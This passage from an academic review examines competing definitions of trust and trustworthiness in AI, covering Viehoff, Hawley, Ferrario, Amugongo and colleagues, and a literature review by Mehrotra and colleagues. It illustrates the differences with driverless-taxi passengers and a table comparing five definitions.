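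- The concept should separate trust from reliance. People need to be able to say that they rely on a slightly drunk friend to drive them home but don't trust him.
- It should explain how trusting can be rational and how trust helps people to cooperate.
- It should account for what people feel when trust fails, which is usually more than disappointment.
- It should make sense of distrust, which differs from simply not trusting. A person neither trusts nor distrusts most of the strangers she passes in the street.

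Viehoff then compares agent-centred accounts with non-agential ones, supposing at first that everyone adopts the same account and knows what it implies. Both kinds meet the first two requirements well. Agent-centred accounts can use Al's point that being trusted gives people an extra reason to do what they are trusted to do, which helps explain cooperation. Nguyen's non-agential account helps people decide what they can safely stop checking. People who have stopped checking on each other can also settle on a joint plan.

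The requirement about feelings seems to favour agent-centred accounts, because only an agent can betray anyone. Viehoff replies that trust between people often fails without betrayal. If a student he trusted to attend an online meeting doesn't turn up, he feels annoyed rather than betrayed. He thinks all failures of trust involve an unexpected reversal, which a violinist also experiences when a bow breaks in a concert. This makes the requirement very easy to meet, since a light bulb that goes out can also surprise someone who never doubted it. Those who care about betrayal will say Viehoff has replaced their requirement with a weaker one.

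Both kinds of account can also explain distrust, Hawley's through commitments and Nguyen's through persistent questioning. Viehoff concludes that neither kind is better than the other as long as people share a concept and understand it.

People don't all share one definition of trust, and they may not use the word as they would define it. Viehoff borrows an example from the philosopher Sally Haslanger. Staff at her children's school would probably have defined a parent as a biological mother or father, but they used the word for whoever mainly looked after the child. Similarly, someone might say that trusting a chatbot just means not checking it, and still partly expect it to care about them. Critics of trust in AI want to prevent this by restricting the word "trust" to people. Viehoff points out that we could instead teach people the broader definition.

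Viehoff's most original argument for a broader concept of trust is that, if machines are not the kind of thing people can trust, people can't distrust them either and can only decline to rely on them. He thinks this would be a serious loss when large companies build technology that is hard to understand and avoid, because distrust brings anger and emotional distance that may protect people. Publicly distrusting a product may also push its designers to meet a higher standard. He therefore leans towards moderate accounts such as Nickel's, which he reads as letting people direct normative expectations at a machine while blaming its designers.

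A defender of the narrow concept can answer that people could still distrust the company. On Hawley's account, a taxi company that advertises safe rides has made a commitment, and a passenger who doesn't expect it to keep that commitment can distrust it. She can also call its cars dangerous, which is a strong criticism. Anger at the car might even help the company by distracting her from the people who decided how often to inspect it. This answer works well when the passenger knows who is responsible, but less well when several firms have built a system together and the user may have good reason for suspicion without knowing which firm to suspect.

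### What a practical definition can hide

Ryan and Al both worry that talk of trustworthy AI shifts responsibility away from companies. Al, quoted by Viehoff, says such talk suggests that developers share responsibility with the system or have none. Viehoff responds with a finding by Malle and Ullman that people who think AI agents can be judged in terms of trust are not more likely to hold these agents fully responsible. This is only partly reassuring, because a company would benefit even if people shifted a small part of the blame to its machines.

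The other main worry is that people will expect goodwill where there is none. A definition in a technical standard can't stop a passenger from understanding "trustworthy" as she would if it described a friend. Viehoff grants that she may be unable to get rid of these associations, which are often unconscious. He thinks the ability to distrust machines may be worth this risk, but accepts that whether it is depends partly on facts about language and behaviour that nobody can predict with confidence.

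A practical definition can also make moral questions seem settled. *The Conditions of Trust*, a thesis that defends what it calls pragmatic pluralism, argues that different forms of trust belong together because they all dispose people to rely on each other to achieve their goals. But it treats this as a description of trust, and argues that deciding when trust in AI is well placed also requires a normative view. Ferrario's measure, for example, could show that passengers have come to trust a taxi more, but not whether the company has treated them fairly.

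Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, go further and deny that trustworthiness is a property a system can have. They describe the EU framework and similar ones as a compliance approach, in which an organisation shows that it deserves trust by passing audits, publishing documents and calculating fairness scores. It could do all this without changing how it treats people. For instance, it might satisfy a transparency rule with explanations that mean nothing to the people affected. People who have experienced surveillance or discrimination may also have good reason to distrust a system that meets every requirement.

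Some researchers draw on Ubuntu, an African philosophy that holds that people become persons through their relationships with others. They see trust as a moral relationship that people build over time, and they hold that users of an AI system have indirect relationships with the people who develop, operate and regulate it. Their principles for developers include respect for persons, concern for the good of the community, and long-term collaboration with the people a system will affect. A taxi company that followed these principles would talk to a district's residents before sending cars there and keep talking to them afterwards.

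This proposal assigns moral obligations to people, as agent-centred philosophers think it should. It suits a clinic or a school, which Amugongo and colleagues use as illustrations, better than a taxi that a visitor takes once. The visitor has no history with the company but still has to decide whether to get in. An inspector who tests the brakes will help her more than the company's good relationship with somebody else's neighbourhood. Amugongo and colleagues want to adapt existing tools, including such checks, rather than abolish them, because they think replacing them all is infeasible.

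### What researchers do in practice

Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, reviewed papers from AIES and FAccT, two major conferences on AI ethics. They found 241 papers from 2018 to 2025 that contained the word "trustworthiness", removed six extended abstracts, then screened the other 235 and kept 43. They required papers to contribute to understanding the trustworthiness of a system, and excluded surveys and papers that called for trustworthiness without defining, measuring or modelling it. Most papers that use the word therefore seem to contribute little to understanding it. Vereschak and colleagues' review of experiments found a similar neglect of definitions.

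According to Mehrotra and colleagues, some researchers use "trustworthiness" to mean an objective attribute of the trustee, and others use it to mean what the trustor perceives. A report that a new display made a taxi "more trustworthy" could mean that the display helped the car's operators prevent crashes, or only that passengers liked it.

Mehrotra and colleagues compared the 43 papers' definitions with the ISO standard, chosen as an internationally recognised benchmark. They conclude that researchers have made progress in defining technical attributes such as robustness and transparency, but have often neglected the social setting in which people use AI. They also describe trustworthiness as a contested concept, shaped by those who have the power to define it. These findings support part of Amugongo and colleagues' complaint, but they depend on interpretation. Three researchers who independently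 coded a quarter of the papers reached only moderate agreement (0.62, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect). The review covers just two conferences, both on the social and ethical side of AI, so work published elsewhere may be more technical still.

### Five definitions and two passengers

Suppose two people each take a driverless taxi home, and both regard it as an appliance without intentions. The first passenger thinks it is safe, but she knows it could crash and looks up at every junction. The second doubts it is safe and gets in only because the last bus has gone. She doesn't watch the road, because her taxi has no stop button and she could do nothing if it went wrong.

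| Definition | Watchful passenger | Stranded passenger | What the definition is good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC: the ability to meet expectations verifiably | No verdict on her, only on the taxi | No verdict on her, only on the taxi | Certifying and buying systems |
| Jacovi and colleagues: belief that the system can keep a contract, plus accepted vulnerability | Trusts the taxi, if the definition covers machines without apparent intentions | Does not trust it, but does not distrust it either, because she accepts the risk | Designing experiments and explanations |
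| Ferrario: the efficiency of appropriate reliance | Trusts it, but less than if she checked less | Trusts it to some degree; her doubts lower her trust, and not checking raises it | Measuring how people work with a system over time |
| Hawley: reliance on someone to meet a commitment | Only relies on the taxi, but may trust the company | Only relies on the taxi, and cannot distrust it | Working out who can let people down |
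| Amugongo and colleagues: a moral relationship built over time | Depends on how the company has treated her and her community | Depends on how the company has treated her and her community | Deciding how developers should treat the people affected |

The definitions differ most on passengers who have no way to stop the car, and a company could exploit the difference. If it removed the stop buttons from all its taxis, many passengers would probably stop watching the road, since they could no longer act on what they saw. A survey based on Jacovi and colleagues' definition might show that fewer of them trusted the cars. But if the company measured trust only by how little passengers watched the road, it could report that trust had risen.
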